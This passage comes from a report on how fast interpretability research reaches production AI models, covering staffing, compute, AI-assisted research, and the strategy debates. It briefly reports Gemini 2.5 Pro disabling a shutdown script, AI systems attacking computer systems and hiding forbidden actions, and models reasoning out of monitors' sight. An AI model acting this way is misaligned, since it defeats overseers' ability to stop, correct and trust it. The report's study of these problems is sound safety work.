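Staffing probably had a large effect. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability. Its own team had 17 people, about a third of the field, after hiring ten during 2023. If ten of them had worked on SAEs for the whole 230 days, a two-person university group would have needed more than three years to put in as many working days. The field has grown since then. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers work on pragmatic interpretability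 alone.

Access and compute also mattered, and compute remains a constraint even for researchers inside a company. Nanda and colleagues found it expensive to apply elaborate methods to Gemini 2.5 Pro, even with Google's resources. When they studied why the model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused by two instructions, one to finish a set of maths problems and one to allow the shutdown. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need tools for examining the model's internals, so they didn't have to port any to Gemini.

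Published recipes, such as Anthropic's from April 2024, let other groups skip some of the rework. Work on one technique moved quickly in 2026. Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, and a post on the forum LessWrong then introduced an improved version, the R-lens. Anthropic reported that by October a project in its fellowship programme had combined that improvement with several of its own and released the code.

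Rework also depends on the language model's design. In April 2024, Anthropic set up a small working group to look for architectures that would be easier to interpret. One target was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer and complicates circuit analysis. Interpretability researchers had spent years trying to remove it.

Some methods avoid most of the porting by training nothing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that carefully chosen ordinary neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search, but usually not classifiers trained on labelled examples. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also argue that neurons are much easier to describe than the field had assumed. Both results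 date from November 2026. If they hold for the largest commercial models, some of these uses may not have needed such large dictionaries.

### Whether AI systems shorten the lags

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) contains some of the best evidence that AI speeds up research. In a March poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

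It also describes an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents made the small-scale research much faster, but the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

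*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on SAE research. In each of 20 tasks, an agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had to find which of the 131,072 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B best represented it. The agent could write its own test texts and see which latents they activated. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, while latents chosen by experts scored 85.6.

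The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding latents that distinguished the concept from similar material (92.9 for the best agent against 98.9 for the experts). They were much worse at finding latents that steered the model towards the concept (31.5 against 57.8), though some of the expert latents came from public steering presets, which may exaggerate this gap. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to automate validation.

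*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chenhao Tan, 2025) argues that the bottleneck has already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Tan's group has also tried to automate some of the reviewing, with an agent that examines a study's code and data as well as the paper to check whether the experiments make sense and the results can be reproduced (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026, *The Story is Not the Science*).

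If AI makes porting and rework four times faster but leaves validation unchanged, the total in the planning sum falls from 730 days to about 560. If validation also becomes four times faster, the total falls to about 180 days, which is still longer than two release intervals.

### Failed methods and changing models

These lags come only from methods that scaled, so a planner also needs the chance of success, which nobody has measured for interpretability methods. If each method had a 40% chance, backing three independent methods would give a 78% chance that at least one worked. SAEs and transcoders don't count as independent because a flaw in the idea of sparse features would affect both. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, similarly called for "a portfolio of different things" in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

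Methods with no reported use yet cause a subtler error in estimating the average lag. When the Opus 4.6 card came out, no release assessment had reported using cross-layer transcoders, more than ten months after their first production result. Excluding them makes the average lag look shorter than it is, and so does counting their lag as ten months, because it is still growing.

Models also change while researchers develop interpretability tools. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of why Claude 3.5 Haiku, by then a year old, gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user states a harmful purpose. Stating such a purpose cut the model's accuracy on 129 questions from 100% to 48%, and suppressing a single latent related to refusal raised it to 93%. The result is unusually clear, but someone would have to repeat the work to learn whether Anthropic's newer models do the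 same thing.

The release interval therefore matters most for methods that already work. A company that wants to use SAEs on every major model has about 70 days to train and check a new SAE, unless it starts on a snapshot from before the model's training ends, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Arriving on time without an answer

An interpretability tool can be ready on schedule without resolving the safety question. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) argues that current methods have made substantial progress in explaining models but "rarely connect understanding to action".

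Anthropic's own targets illustrate the difficulty of planning this research. In the May 2026 version of its roadmap, Anthropic set a target of 1 October for alignment assessments that incorporated interpretability findings. It also planned to validate its methods on intentionally misaligned models. On 19 October it reported that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence, and that it had tested its safety arguments on misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. It then retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals are most effective.

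The company had the methods in use by roughly the planned date, but their validation fell short. Even full success would have shown only that the assessments used interpretability, which is much easier than showing that interpretability would catch a dangerous model.

### Positions on timing and strategy

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets the more demanding goal and describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability could work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing problems even in very advanced AI. But he also writes that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

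By those estimates, the full MRI would arrive three to nine years after powerful AI. Amodei proposes more research, along with export controls on chips to preserve a lead of one or two years over China. Democracies could use part of that lead for interpretability. By the essay's figures, the lead would close only part of the gap, though Amodei says partial progress still helps.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. He treats interpretability as one of four defences against AI that acts on its own, along with better training, monitoring of models in use, and coordination across industry and society. A plan with several defences is less vulnerable to delays in any one of them.

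In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team used to focus mainly on taking models apart into interpretable components. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch less. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to work out why. A new method that took as long as SAEs did would be ready about six months after the 18-month limit, so this timeframe favours methods that already run on production models.

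Nanda and colleagues recommend validating ideas earlier. They no longer treat near-complete reverse engineering as their main goal, and they advise researchers to try simple methods first and test them on proxy tasks. Their own team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. If a team had ten ideas that would each take 230 days to port and rework, and two-week tests eliminated eight, it would spend 600 days, including the tests, instead of 2,300. The saving disappears if the tests eliminate the one idea that would have worked.

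Critics worry about this. One commenter on the post argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Nanda and colleagues agree that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but they think too much of it already does. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. Nanda and colleagues had already given the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is harsher, arguing that work on metrics crowds out understanding and that natural language autoencoders can invent the thoughts researchers are trying to monitor.

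In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao makes the fullest case for continuing with small models. Gao is first author on OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder paper, but he was giving a personal view. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future AI may look very different from current models, and that a method whose workings people understand is more likely to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

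Gao accepts that some of the methods he favours cannot scale to frontier models. He thinks they would still be useful because researchers could learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2. The lag from a small model to a production model is the wrong measure for such work, because the knowledge is supposed to carry over even if the method doesn't. One commenter replied that full human understanding of an AI system is unattainable, and that a more modest goal would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.

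*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two sides. It credits the pragmatic side with grounding its work in actual behaviour but argues that both miss something.

Much of this disagreement is about how soon the methods will be needed. Another commenter on Gao's post, who supported ambitious work, suggested that a line of research should count as "promising" if it could produce something useful given ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Over ten years, a two-year lag matters little, and a team has time to fail several times. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, a method that exists only on small models today will not be ready in time unless AI systems speed up validation far more than they have so far.
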